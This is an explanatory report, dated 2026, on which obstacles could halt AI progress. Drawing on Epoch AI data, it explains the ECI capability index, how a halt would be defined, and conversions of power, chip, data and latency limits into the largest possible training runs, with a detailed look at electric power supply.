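# What could halt AI progress: ranking the obstacles and comparing expert lists

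## What drives AI progress and what would count as a halt

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that normally requires human thought, such as translating a letter, writing a program or proving a theorem. The leading systems today are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks using other software. They have improved fast for several years. Many experts have listed obstacles that might slow or halt this improvement: electric power, chips, data, the limits of current methods, money, and deliberate stops by companies or governments. Their lists disagree, partly because they answer different questions. Ranking the obstacles therefore requires an explanation of what drives progress and a way to tell whether it has halted.

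### The inputs and how they depend on one another

A company that wants a better model needs compute (the amount of calculation it can do to train and run the model), training data, methods, researchers to find them, and money for all of it.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts, piece by piece, what comes next in a vast body of text and other data. After each guess, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer slightly more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Engineers call the long computation that produces a model a training run and measure its size in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations.

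Pretraining follows scaling laws, which are measured regularities in how prediction error falls as compute, data and model size grow. If, to use invented figures, ten times the compute cuts the error by a tenth, then cutting it by another tenth takes a hundred times the original compute. Steady gains therefore need inputs that keep multiplying, which is why a shortage of electrical transformers or memory chips can matter to AI when it hardly matters to most software.

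Scaling laws describe a model's prediction error, however, and lower error translates less predictably into the abilities people want from a model. According to *AI in 2030*, a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, once performance on a task begins to improve with scale, it tends to keep improving predictably. This pattern doesn't help forecast progress on tasks where models have not begun to improve. Epoch also finds that more training compute yields more capable models in reinforcement learning.

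According to Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that trend continues, the leading models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of those that led when the study appeared. The chips for such a run would cost around 200 billion dollars and draw gigawatts of power, close to the average demand of a large city. Growth in compute therefore requires more chips, power and capital at the same time, because someone has to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity before the model earns any revenue.

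Epoch projected that the total stock of computing power in leading AI chips would grow 2.3-fold a year, about half the rate of the largest training runs. Runs can outgrow the stock for a while because a single frontier run occupied only about 2.5% of it. If both trends held, that share would roughly double each year and reach the entire world stock in five to seven years. No company will ever get every chip in the world, so growth in the largest runs would have to slow sooner unless chip supply grows faster. Supply growth has not sped up much. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 put growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

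Because AI progress needs its inputs together, only some shortages matter at any moment. A company with a warehouse full of chips and no grid connection gains nothing from more chips. The binding constraint is the limit that would let progress go faster now if it were relaxed a little. Once it is relaxed, another constraint becomes binding, perhaps one that nobody had listed because it had never slowed progress before.

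Whether compute deserves this central place is disputed, and the answer strongly affects how someone would rank the obstacles. Better methods and better data also improve models, sometimes abruptly. Epoch AI replies that the most important methods were general ones that let developers use more compute, a point it takes from Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. It adds that there is some evidence that researchers need compute to discover new methods, and that reinforcement learning turns compute into new training data. These arguments are reasonable, but Epoch itself calls the role of methods a key uncertainty, and Google DeepMind, a large buyer of compute, commissioned the study. The hardest case to classify is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Earlier systems could already spend extra compute on an answer, but reinforcement learning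 made that spending far more effective. Someone who considers this a new method will worry most about the supply of ideas, while someone who thinks it worked only once models had become large enough will worry most about chips and power.

Researchers used to be the input to AI progress that changed slowest, but that is less clear now that AI does part of their work. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Rising usage doesn't necessarily mean rising output, because a researcher can use a lot of compute on a bad idea.

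### A yardstick for progress

A single test is a poor measure of progress because the best models soon score near 100% on it, and it can no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests, or benchmarks, into one scale. The index covered nearly 40 benchmarks at launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and now covers more than 50. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its overall capability. It infers each benchmark's difficulty from models that took several benchmarks, so an old model and a new one can be placed on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same one.

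The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When the index came out, Epoch noted that five points corresponded to about a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an independent evaluator. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that AI completes half the time.

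The pace depends a little on where one splits the series. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after it. When Epoch AI splits the series at September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, it finds 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. At five points per doubling, 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every 130 days. Globaia, a group that charts global trends, reports that METR's own data give 129 days from 2023 onward. The agreement is reassuring, though the two measures are not fully independent.

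On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index at 166. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was at 174 in Globaia's chart of Epoch's data. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), and that model and Fable 5.2 now hold the top two places on the index.

The record rose 24 points in about fifteen months, from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2. That is about 19 points a year, which is above the trend, so no halt or slowdown is visible.

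It is harder to say whether progress has sped up. Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds models and tests, which changes existing scores. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126 in one of Epoch's tables and 122 in Globaia's later chart. Part of the jump from 166 to 174 could come from such a refit. METR examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary of METR's report, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since, on the company's own version of the index. That is a speed-up of 1.9 times, but it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A single jump late in 2025 would fit the data about as well as a lasting acceleration.

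### When a halt would show

Epoch AI's table of models that set a record on the index has thirteen entries, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or one every 53 days on average. The longest gap between records was 104 days, between OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lead has also passed from one company to another 12 times since GPT-4, according to Globaia.

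A halt, then, is twelve months in which no model from any company sets a new record on the index. A slowdown is growth clearly below the earlier trend, such as fewer than seven points in a year. If records arrived at random at their recent pace, a given year would have about a one in a thousand chance of bringing none. A serious obstacle would change that pace, so this is not a forecast, but a year without a record would be very unlikely to be bad luck.

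AI has nearly gone twelve months without a new record once. GPT-4 led from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus beat it by a third of a point 352 days later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that no later model has led for even a third as long. If a record counts only when it beats the old one by more than the error on a typical recent score, about three points, the gap lasted fifteen months, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yet few people would now say that AI progress stopped in 2023. One company had jumped ahead, and the others spent the year catching up. Anthropic's Claude 2, released four months after GPT-4, scored almost seven points lower. Before declaring a halt after twelve months without a record, it therefore makes sense to check whether the rest of the field is still improving.

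The index can also go flat while AI is still improving. If models come close to full marks on every benchmark in the index, their scores bunch together and the record stalls because there are no harder tests. Companies may also keep their best models private, so the published record stops while their work continues. The index can overstate progress too, because developers sometimes train with particular benchmarks in mind, which Epoch AI acknowledges can inflate scores. Epoch has since moved the index to a new statistical model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the new model gives better-justified error estimates. This helps with noise, but not with tests that are too easy or models that nobody outside the company can try.

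### Three questions that look like one

"What will stop AI?" can mean at least three things.

Obstacles to AI progress can be ranked in three ways. The first is by which would constrain progress soonest, and the top obstacle may be mundane, such as a shortage of one component that suppliers resolve within a year. The second is by how likely each is to halt progress by a given date, which excludes shortages that only slow progress, however certain they are. The third is by how much damage each would do if it took effect. This ignores probability, so it tends to favour dramatic obstacles, such as a worldwide ban, over likely ones.

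An invented example shows how far the answers can diverge.

| | Obstacle A | Obstacle B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of binding by 2030 | 60% | 10% |
| Cut in growth if it binds | 20% | 100% |
| Expected loss of growth | 12% | 10% |
| Chance of halting progress | 0% | 10% |

A is more likely to bind, but B would be more severe. A is barely ahead on expected loss, which is probability times severity, and the two would tie if A's chance of binding were 50% instead of 60%. Experts' guesses about such probabilities differ by far more than ten percentage points, so the order of two items this close means little. B ranks clearly higher on the chance of a halt, because A cannot cause one. A would slow the index's growth from 14 points a year to about 11, a difference that might not show up in one year's noisy scores.

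The table also leaves out how long each obstacle lasts, which can outweigh the factors it includes. If A lasts five years and B lasts one, A removes 0.6 of a year's normal growth in expectation and B only 0.1. If the durations are swapped, the figures become 0.12 and 0.5. A severity ranking is therefore incomplete unless it includes the time needed to remove each obstacle, for example by building a power station or repealing a law.

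### What a ranker has to state in advance

Four choices turn a list into something that can be right or wrong: the event, the date, the place and the measure.

The event is what an obstacle is supposed to cause. In Epoch AI's list, the event is a deviation from its trends up to 2030. It names as the most credible reasons a change in investor sentiment or tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a shift in how people make AI, such as the automation of research. The last of these would probably speed progress up, so it fits a list of deviations but not a list of obstacles, and a reader who copied the items without the event would not notice the difference. Similarly, an estimate of the largest training run that the 2030 power supply allows is an estimate of compute, and is little help in predicting how good the resulting model would be.

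The date matters because supplies expand at different speeds. A missing grid connection may be impossible to fix within two years, even if enough money would fix it within ten. Place matters because a law or a local shortage can stop work in one country while developers elsewhere keep raising the world record.

The measure of progress is the easiest part of a definition of a halt to leave out. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the index, yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch tried on its own work tasks, including these two, met the standard it sets for employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models scored 65% on average. That paper also points out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that the economic effects of AI seem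 to be growing more slowly than benchmark scores. Someone who measures progress by its economic effects could see a slowdown in a year when the index sets six records, without either measure being wrong.

Lists written without making these choices are fairly easy to spot. They put different kinds of things side by side, such as "energy", "hallucinations" and "regulation", without naming a result that all three are supposed to cause. They count one obstacle twice, as when "chips" and "capital" both appear because chips are expensive. Often they give no date, so they can never be proved wrong. A quick check is to add "by 2028, anywhere in the world, on the ECI" to the heading and see whether the order still makes sense. If the order changes, or if nobody can tell, the author had not decided which question to answer.

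## Expressing each physical limit as a largest possible training run

Utilities measure electric power in gigawatts, chipmakers count chips by the million, and AI companies count text in trillions of words, so nobody can rank these supplies until they are in one unit. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., 2024) converts each of them into the largest training run it would allow by 2030. Epoch AI published this forecast in August 2024, more than two years ago, and some of its inputs have changed a lot since, so the method has held up better than the numbers.

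A forecaster projects the 2030 supply of one input, such as power, estimates what share of it one developer could put into a single run, and converts that share into FLOP. After doing this for every input, the forecaster takes the smallest result, because a run needs all its inputs at once.

In mid-2024 the largest training runs used about 5e25 FLOP (5 followed by 25 zeros), and their size had been growing about fourfold a year. If that trend continued for six more years, their size would grow by a factor of 4⁶, or 4,096, to about 2e29 FLOP. By Epoch AI's figures, a run of that size would be about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, which was about 10,000 times as large as that of GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019. Any input that limits runs to less than 2e29 FLOP would break the trend by 2030.

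### Power, chips and data in FLOP

The power calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 and trained on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 with its share of the servers, network and cooling, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much calculation per watt by 2030. It also expected another doubling from using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, and runs that last three times as long. Together, these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 208, and 208 times 27 MW is about 6 gigawatts (GW).

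Only the first two factors are efficiency in the ordinary sense. A run that lasts three times as long draws less power at any moment but uses the same amount of energy. Companies also partly choose how long a run lasts. Llama 3.1 took 72 days to train, and a company that trains its 2030 model in ten weeks instead of seven months needs three times the power.

Epoch AI estimated that US data centres had about 40 GW of power capacity in 2024 and that 15% growth a year would bring this to about 90 GW by 2030. Websites, cloud storage and other ordinary uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the most AI chips, probably Google, held about a third of them and might put 80% of its share into one training run. That run could therefore get about 26% of the 30 GW, or 8 GW. It would have to be spread over several sites, because a single campus seemed unlikely to offer more than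 5 GW. Epoch thought the links between sites could carry enough data for this.

So the estimate was that 8 GW would be available and 6 GW needed. That margin is sensitive to the assumed growth rate, because the 30 GW for AI is the difference between two large numbers. If total capacity grew 10% a year instead of 15%, only about 12 GW would remain for AI and about 3 GW for the run. At 20% growth, there would be about 60 GW for AI and 16 GW for the run. Epoch considered all three rates achievable, which helps explain why the top of its final range for power is a hundred times the bottom.

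Chip supply converts more directly into the size of a training run. An H100 can do about 2e15 8-bit operations a second. If they run at 40% of that speed, 16 million H100s can complete 2e29 FLOP in six months. Epoch AI projected that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. It expected the main limits to be advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one working chip, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked fast memory that sits beside the processor. Its median forecast was that one run could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s, enough for 9e29 FLOP.

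For data, the unit is the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. Epoch AI put the text on the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens. A widely used rule from 2022, known as Chinchilla after the model that its authors trained, recommends 20 training tokens for each of a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. That makes 25 trillion parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

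6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion ≈ 8e28 FLOP

This falls short of the trend. But the compute used in a training run grows with the square of the data, because twice as much text supports a model twice as large. The largest known training sets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens. The web held about 30 times as much text, enough for a run using about 900 times as much compute.

Squaring also magnifies any uncertainty about the amount of data. Epoch AI counted images and video as well as text, with a central guess of 22 tokens per image and a plausible range of 2 to 290. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video add over 400 trillion tokens, nearly as much as all the text. After allowing for low-quality material and for training on the same data several times, Epoch estimated that there are 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion usable tokens.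 The top of that range is about 50 times the bottom, which corresponds to a difference of more than 2,000 times in compute.

Unlike the power and chip calculations, the data calculation doesn't need to estimate one developer's share of the supply. Google and Microsoft can't both use the same gigawatt, but they can both train on the same web page. Competition between developers therefore hardly affects the data limit, except where publishers sell exclusive rights or keep their material off the open web.

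### The latency wall

Time can limit a training run even when power, chips and data are plentiful. A language model consists of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before it. The training software feeds the model a batch of text, adjusts the parameters, and only then starts on the next batch. Many chips can divide up the work on one layer, but they can't start the next layer until they have finished this one and exchanged results. Each exchange takes some microseconds. These delays, or latencies, set a minimum length for the whole run:

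minimum duration = delay per layer × number of layers × number of batches

Epoch AI first worked this out for chips that wait only for others in the same server, with a delay of about 120 microseconds per layer. It assumed a run of at most nine months and batches of 60 million tokens, the size GPT-4 is rumoured to have used. The largest model that fits these assumptions would have 700 trillion parameters and about 900 layers. Each batch would take at least a tenth of a second, so about 230 million batches would fill the nine months, and the run would use 6e31 FLOP. In a real cluster of that size, servers also have to wait for one another, which raises the delay to about 400 microseconds per layer and lowers the limit to 7e30 FLOP.

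These delays made no practical difference in 2024, when a chip typically spent a millisecond or more on each multiplication. They set a hard limit because adding chips doesn't shorten them. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) contrast them with a shortage of bandwidth, the amount of data a network can carry per second. Doubling a cluster that is short of bandwidth still gets 60% to 70% more work done, but once delays are the limit, the added chips contribute nothing. Developers can fund research into faster connections, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that anything like present technology could cut the delays by more than a factor of ten.

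Developers can also make the batches larger, so that the run has fewer of them. How far this works depends on the critical batch size. Each batch gives the software an estimate of how to adjust the model, and a larger batch gives a less noisy estimate. Beyond some size the estimate is already good enough, and more text barely improves it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from 2018 for the improvement that one step brings:

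improvement = maximum improvement ÷ (1 + critical size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, a step achieves half of the maximum improvement. Doubling the batch from there doubles the compute per step but raises the improvement only to two-thirds of the maximum.

The largest possible run rises with the square of the batch size, so it depends heavily on how fast the critical batch size grows as models get larger. Epoch AI assumed that it grows as the cube root of the number of parameters, which it called speculative, and arrived at a final range of 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph started from the same rule and put the absolute limit at about 1e31 FLOP for a three-month run. They also tried a faster rule that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported, which would let runs grow to about 3e33 FLOP before the chips lost much efficiency.

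Later measurements suggest that Epoch's cube-root rule is somewhat pessimistic. *Power Lines* (2025) reports evidence that the critical batch size grows as the 0.47th power of the amount of training data and hardly depends on model size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also attributes most of the growth to data. If data and parameters both grow a thousandfold, Epoch's rule allows batches 10 times larger, while the 0.47 exponent allows batches 26 times larger. However, that exponent comes from a model with 302 million parameters, and the model at Epoch's wall has about two million times as many.

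There is also practical evidence that developers can use larger batches. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) started a training run with small batches and enlarged them as the critical size rose. Their one-billion-parameter model reached a slightly lower error than the original run in 43% fewer steps.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also describe a problem that arises at a smaller scale, which Epoch AI mentions only in passing. In their simulations, H100 chips start to lose much of their time to moving data at about 2e28 FLOP, a tenth of the size on trend for 2030. Beyond that point, a run needs more chips and more power for each FLOP it completes. Faster links between servers could raise that threshold to about 4e29 FLOP, so it is probably not a hard limit, but it suggests that Epoch's estimates of the largest run that power and chips allow are a little too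 high.

### Four ranges and several possible orders

The table shows Epoch AI's range for each input, in FLOP. Epoch gives an 80% chance that the true limit is within this range. The middle value is the same factor away from both ends, because an ordinary average of numbers so far apart would be close to the upper end.

| Input | Low end | Middle | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2e28 | 2e29 | 2e30 |
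| Chips | 1e29 | 7e29 | 5e30 |
| Data | 6e28 | 3e30 | 2e32 |
| Latency | 3e30 | 2e31 | 1e32 |

In the middle column, the limits from tightest to loosest are power, chips, data and latency. Data moves ahead of chips at the low ends of the ranges and falls to last, behind the latency wall, at the high ends. Someone could therefore use Epoch's figures to present data as the second most urgent problem by quoting only the low ends, or as no problem at all by quoting only the high ends.

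Each limit in the middle column is only 3.5 to 5 times the one above it, a gap that training runs growing fourfold a year would close in about a year. The range for power alone spans more than three years of growth at that rate. Epoch's power range also covers only the United States, whereas its ranges for chips and data are global. Epoch AI notes that Chinese companies had installed over a terawatt of generating capacity in the preceding decade, so for a developer free to build abroad, power might drop below chips in the order.

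A better way to tell which input is likely to run out first is to estimate how often each limit would be the smallest of the four. We can do this roughly by treating each range as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the four limits as independent. Power is then the smallest in about 59% of cases, chips in 23%, data in 17% and latency in fewer than 1%. This order matches the middle column, but there is about a 40% chance that one of the other limits is smaller than power.

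### Why correlated inputs matter

Epoch AI treated its inputs as dependent on one another. For each uncertain number, such as the growth of chip production, it guessed a low, a middle and a high value. A computer then drew a random value for every number, calculated the four limits, and repeated this many times. The spread of the results gave the ranges in the table.

If the computer drew every value separately, many of its simulated futures would be implausible. A world that invests heavily in chips, for example, will probably invest in power stations too. Epoch therefore set a correlation of 0.5 between the growth of US data-centre power and the growth of chip production, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means the two always rise and fall together. It set correlations of 0.7 between the amounts of text, images and video on the internet.

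Suppose that power and chips each have a 30% chance of falling short of the trend. The chance that at least one falls short is 51% if the two are independent, but 30% if they always fall short together. This difference grows as a forecaster adds more limits. In the rough calculation above, the smallest of the four limits has a median of about 1e29 FLOP if they are independent and 2e29 if they are perfectly correlated. A forecaster who ignored the correlations could therefore arrive at half of Epoch's headline figure while using the same supply estimates.

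Two correlations in Epoch AI's published list look wrong. Epoch explains that developers will train for longer if power or chips are scarce, so supply growth should correlate negatively with run length, but the list gives +0.5 for both power and chips. Epoch does use a negative number for the similar link between run length and improvements in chip efficiency. If the simulation used the positive sign, slow growth in supply coincided with short runs, and the ranges for power and chips came out wider than Epoch's reasoning implies.

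### Where the method can mislead

Taking the smallest limit assumes that no input can replace another, or in economic terms, that the elasticity of substitution is zero. This is nearly true for latency but inaccurate for data, because a developer who runs out of text can train a larger model on the text it has. Epoch AI estimated that developers might exceed the recommended ratio of compute to data by up to 3,000 times before the benefit of extra compute fell to a tenth of normal.

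Developers can also use AI to write new training text, known as synthetic data. Epoch estimates that this would roughly double the compute a model needs, since generating the text would take about as much compute as training on it. In 2024 nobody had shown that this works for pretraining at the largest scale, and Epoch left synthetic data out of its range. If it does work, a shortage of text makes progress more expensive but doesn't stop it.

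Power can run short before chips do and still be easier to expand, so its rank depends on whether limits are ordered by which comes first or by which is hardest to remove. Epoch AI considered power more flexible than chips because many companies supply energy and few can make advanced chips. It estimated that even in 2030 the infrastructure to power a training run would cost only about 40% as much as the chips. Developers who planned three to five years ahead could have new power stations built, though grid connections and transmission lines might take longer.

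The power and chip limits are proportional to the share of supply that one run can take. Epoch AI assumed a share of 26% in 2024, about ten times the 2.5% it reported for frontier runs a year later. If developers kept to 2.5%, the power limit would fall from 2e29 to about 2e28. They could use far more of their chips for one run if they thought it worthwhile, so 26% is a better estimate of what is possible than of what companies normally do.

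Part of the share goes to running finished models for customers. Epoch AI assumed that a company uses as much compute to run each year's models as it used to train them. If training compute grows fourfold a year, training the new model then takes four units of compute for every unit used to run the old one, or 80% of the total. Reasoning models use far more compute per answer than the chatbots of 2024, but even if running models took half of all compute, the largest training run would shrink only to about five-eighths of its size, a small change compared with a hundredfold range.

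Epoch AI said that its calculation leaves out whether developers would be willing to pay for such runs. This omission matters most for the highest limits. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of 1e30 FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. Epoch expected a dollar to buy eight times as much computing by 2030. Even then, a run at the high end of the latency range would cost over 12 trillion dollars, so developers would almost certainly run out of money before reaching that limit.

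The calculation also assumes that the largest training run is a good stand-in for progress, an assumption that failed within a year. *Power & grid demand*, a website that republishes Epoch's data, lists GPT-4.5 at about 4e26 FLOP and its successor, GPT-5, at about 6e25. xAI's Grok 4 used about 5e26. These are estimates, since companies rarely publish such figures, but OpenAI seems to have improved its best model while using about a sixth of the training compute. A cap on the largest run would not have prevented that improvement.

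The starting numbers have also changed. By August 2025 the largest runs drew 100 to 150 MW each, according to S&P Global, up from Llama's 27 MW. Epoch AI has since redone the power calculation and expects the largest runs to need 4 to 16 GW by 2030, so the original 6 GW is now near the bottom of the range. EPRI, the research institute of the US electricity industry, has raised its projection of data-centre demand in 2030 by about 60%. A forecaster can update each of these numbers separately and repeat the calculation.

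Changes in how companies train models are harder to correct for. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter describes models that use all their parameters on every token. GPT-4 and many later models use only some of them, which saves compute. Epoch AI noted that such sparse models could exhaust the available data in runs at least ten times smaller, but set this aside because the scaling laws for them were poorly understood. A tenfold cut would lower the middle of the data range to about 3e29 FLOP, which is less than the figure for chips and only slightly more than the figure for power.

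Reinforcement learning has the opposite effect because it turns compute into training data. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute could therefore keep growing even if the supply of human-written data grew much more slowly. But reinforcement learning may also bring the latency wall closer, because a model has to write out each attempt at a task token by token before a grader can score it. Epoch's formula doesn't include that wait.

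## Electric power

Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that power was the input most likely to run out first. AI companies have since built their first sites that draw more than a gigawatt, and much of the argument is now about how fast electricity can reach the chips.

### How much power AI uses

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch multiplies the number of chips of each type by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networks, cooling and other overhead. The result is the capacity needed if every chip ran at full power at once, so it overstates actual use and would include chips still in warehouses.

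The US share is less certain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers over 500 systems, and US owners held about 75% of their computing power, according to a summary on Human Progress. Epoch assumes 50% in its own power forecasts. The US share of 30 GW would therefore be between 15 and about 22 GW.

By late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 GW. Average power use at these sites is typically 60% to 80% of capacity. The 86 sites it was tracking in September held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. If the 99 sites hold about half, and the rest of the world's AI compute needs similar power per unit, total capacity worldwide is now around 40 GW.

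The largest site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW for the computing hardware alone. Earlier in November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed it at 946 MW, behind the 1,037 MW site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch expects about 80% of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong.

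The record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace it would pass 4 GW by mid-2028, but the largest site Epoch expects by then is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, at about 2.3 GW. Epoch counts only projects under construction. A larger site could still be running by then, since the biggest ones now go from empty land to operation in under two years, but its builders would have to start almost immediately.

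*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by EPRI and Epoch AI, forecasts that the largest training run of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. It starts from runs that drew a little over 100 MW in 2025. If each year compute grows 4.5-fold, chips do 40% more work per watt and runs get 15% longer, power has to grow by 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8-fold a year. The forecast uses growth rates of 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI did not model in detail whether suppliers could deliver that much power, and it is least sure of the upper end.

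Forecasts of total demand have risen quickly. In August 2025, Epoch and EPRI thought US AI capacity could plausibly exceed 50 GW by 2030, while Anthropic expected the country to need at least that much by 2028. A year later, Ostrovsky wrote in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) that US AI data centres could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. For comparison, all of US industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

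### Four problems called a power shortage

A country can have too few power stations to meet demand. In the United States, a typical solar, wind or battery project takes about five years from permits to completion, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. But utilities build the grid for the hottest and coldest days of the year, and the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional points out that the grid usually has more supply than it needs.

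Data centres often can't get a grid connection even when electricity is available. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that this is the main problem in the United States. New power plants wait a median of 55 months to connect to the grid, compared with under 20 in 2005, and a new transmission line takes about a decade. A company that can build a data centre in two years therefore finishes long before the grid around it can expand.

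Equipment can also be in short supply. Generators need turbines, and the grid needs transformers to change the voltage. The backlog for gas turbines stretches into the early 2030s, so a company that orders one now may wait four years or more. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also lists transformers and switchgear as scarce but gives no waiting times for them.

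Finally, one site can lack power even when the country has enough. The utility AEP Ohio had to pause all new data-centre connections, which threatened the growth of Meta's Prometheus site. Meta got approval for a 400 MW gas plant next to the site and later raised the planned size to 700 MW. The wait for power can be very short if the owner generates its own. xAI, now SpaceXAI, opened a 140 MW data centre in 122 days by installing gas turbines.

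### The case for putting power first

CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* makes the boldest version of this argument. It proposes that AI capability grows with the available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, measured in tokens per joule. It concludes that power, rather than silicon, now limits how fast companies can deploy new computing capacity. Part of its evidence is a 2024 investor presentation in which ASML, the main supplier of the machines that print advanced chips, warned that energy use could limit training.

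The formula can't establish that conclusion, because compute equals power times compute per watt but also equals the number of chips times compute per chip, and neither equation shows which input is scarce. The evidence of scarcity is the wait for connections and equipment. CSIS accepts that markets can fix such shortages eventually, but worries that competition with China won't leave enough time. Fortune (2025) reported the technology analyst Rui Ma's finding that people in China's AI industry treated energy as a solved problem.

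Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) say in *US Grid Constraints* that the American grid can't add capacity fast enough for the largest AI companies. They expect that by 2028 more than half of each year's new data-centre capacity will rely on "behind-the-meter" power, which is generated on site. McKinsey's *Powering AI* also finds a short-term US power shortfall likely.

This evidence is strong, but most of it is about the grid. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports 75 GW of firm orders for on-site power equipment as of September 2026, two and a half times the capacity needed to run every AI chip sold by the end of 2025. Companies would hardly order so much if they could easily connect to the grid, but the orders also show that they have found another way to get power and will pay for it.

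### Why power costs less than waiting for it

Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The main reason, according to Ostrovsky, is that energy is cheap compared with hardware, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford to power them.

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, should cost well over 40 billion dollars for about 1.2 GW, or at least 33 billion per gigawatt. That is in line with the estimate in *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, by Majkut, McGeady and Harithas, of 2 trillion dollars for 40 to 90 GW, which works out at 22 to 50 billion per gigawatt.

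If an on-site gas plant costs $2.5 billion per gigawatt, it would add less than 8% to the cost of the campus. If the campus instead buys electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt running all year costs about $0.9 billion. The campus itself costs $6.6 billion a year when spread over five years, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the total annual cost by only about 12%.

Waiting for power is much more expensive. A finished campus without power loses about 550 million dollars of its value each month, so a gas plant pays for itself if it lets the campus open five months earlier. In its 2024 forecast, Epoch assumed that power infrastructure would cost 40% as much as the chips in 2030. Even at that ratio, a company would lose more by leaving its chips idle for several years than by paying for the infrastructure.

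Solar power with batteries is another option. Cipher's *Here are four fast solutions in the current 'race' for power* reports that former energy officials from both parties favour it because factories can mass-produce the parts and crews can install them quickly. It costs more than gas. If panels average a fifth of their rated output, a constant gigawatt takes at least 5 GW of panels, plus perhaps 18 GWh of batteries for the night. At assumed prices of $1 per watt and $200 per kilowatt-hour, the panels and batteries would cost $8.6 billion, about a quarter of the cost of the campus. But most battery systems today discharge within a few hours, and the site would still need another supply for a cloudy week.

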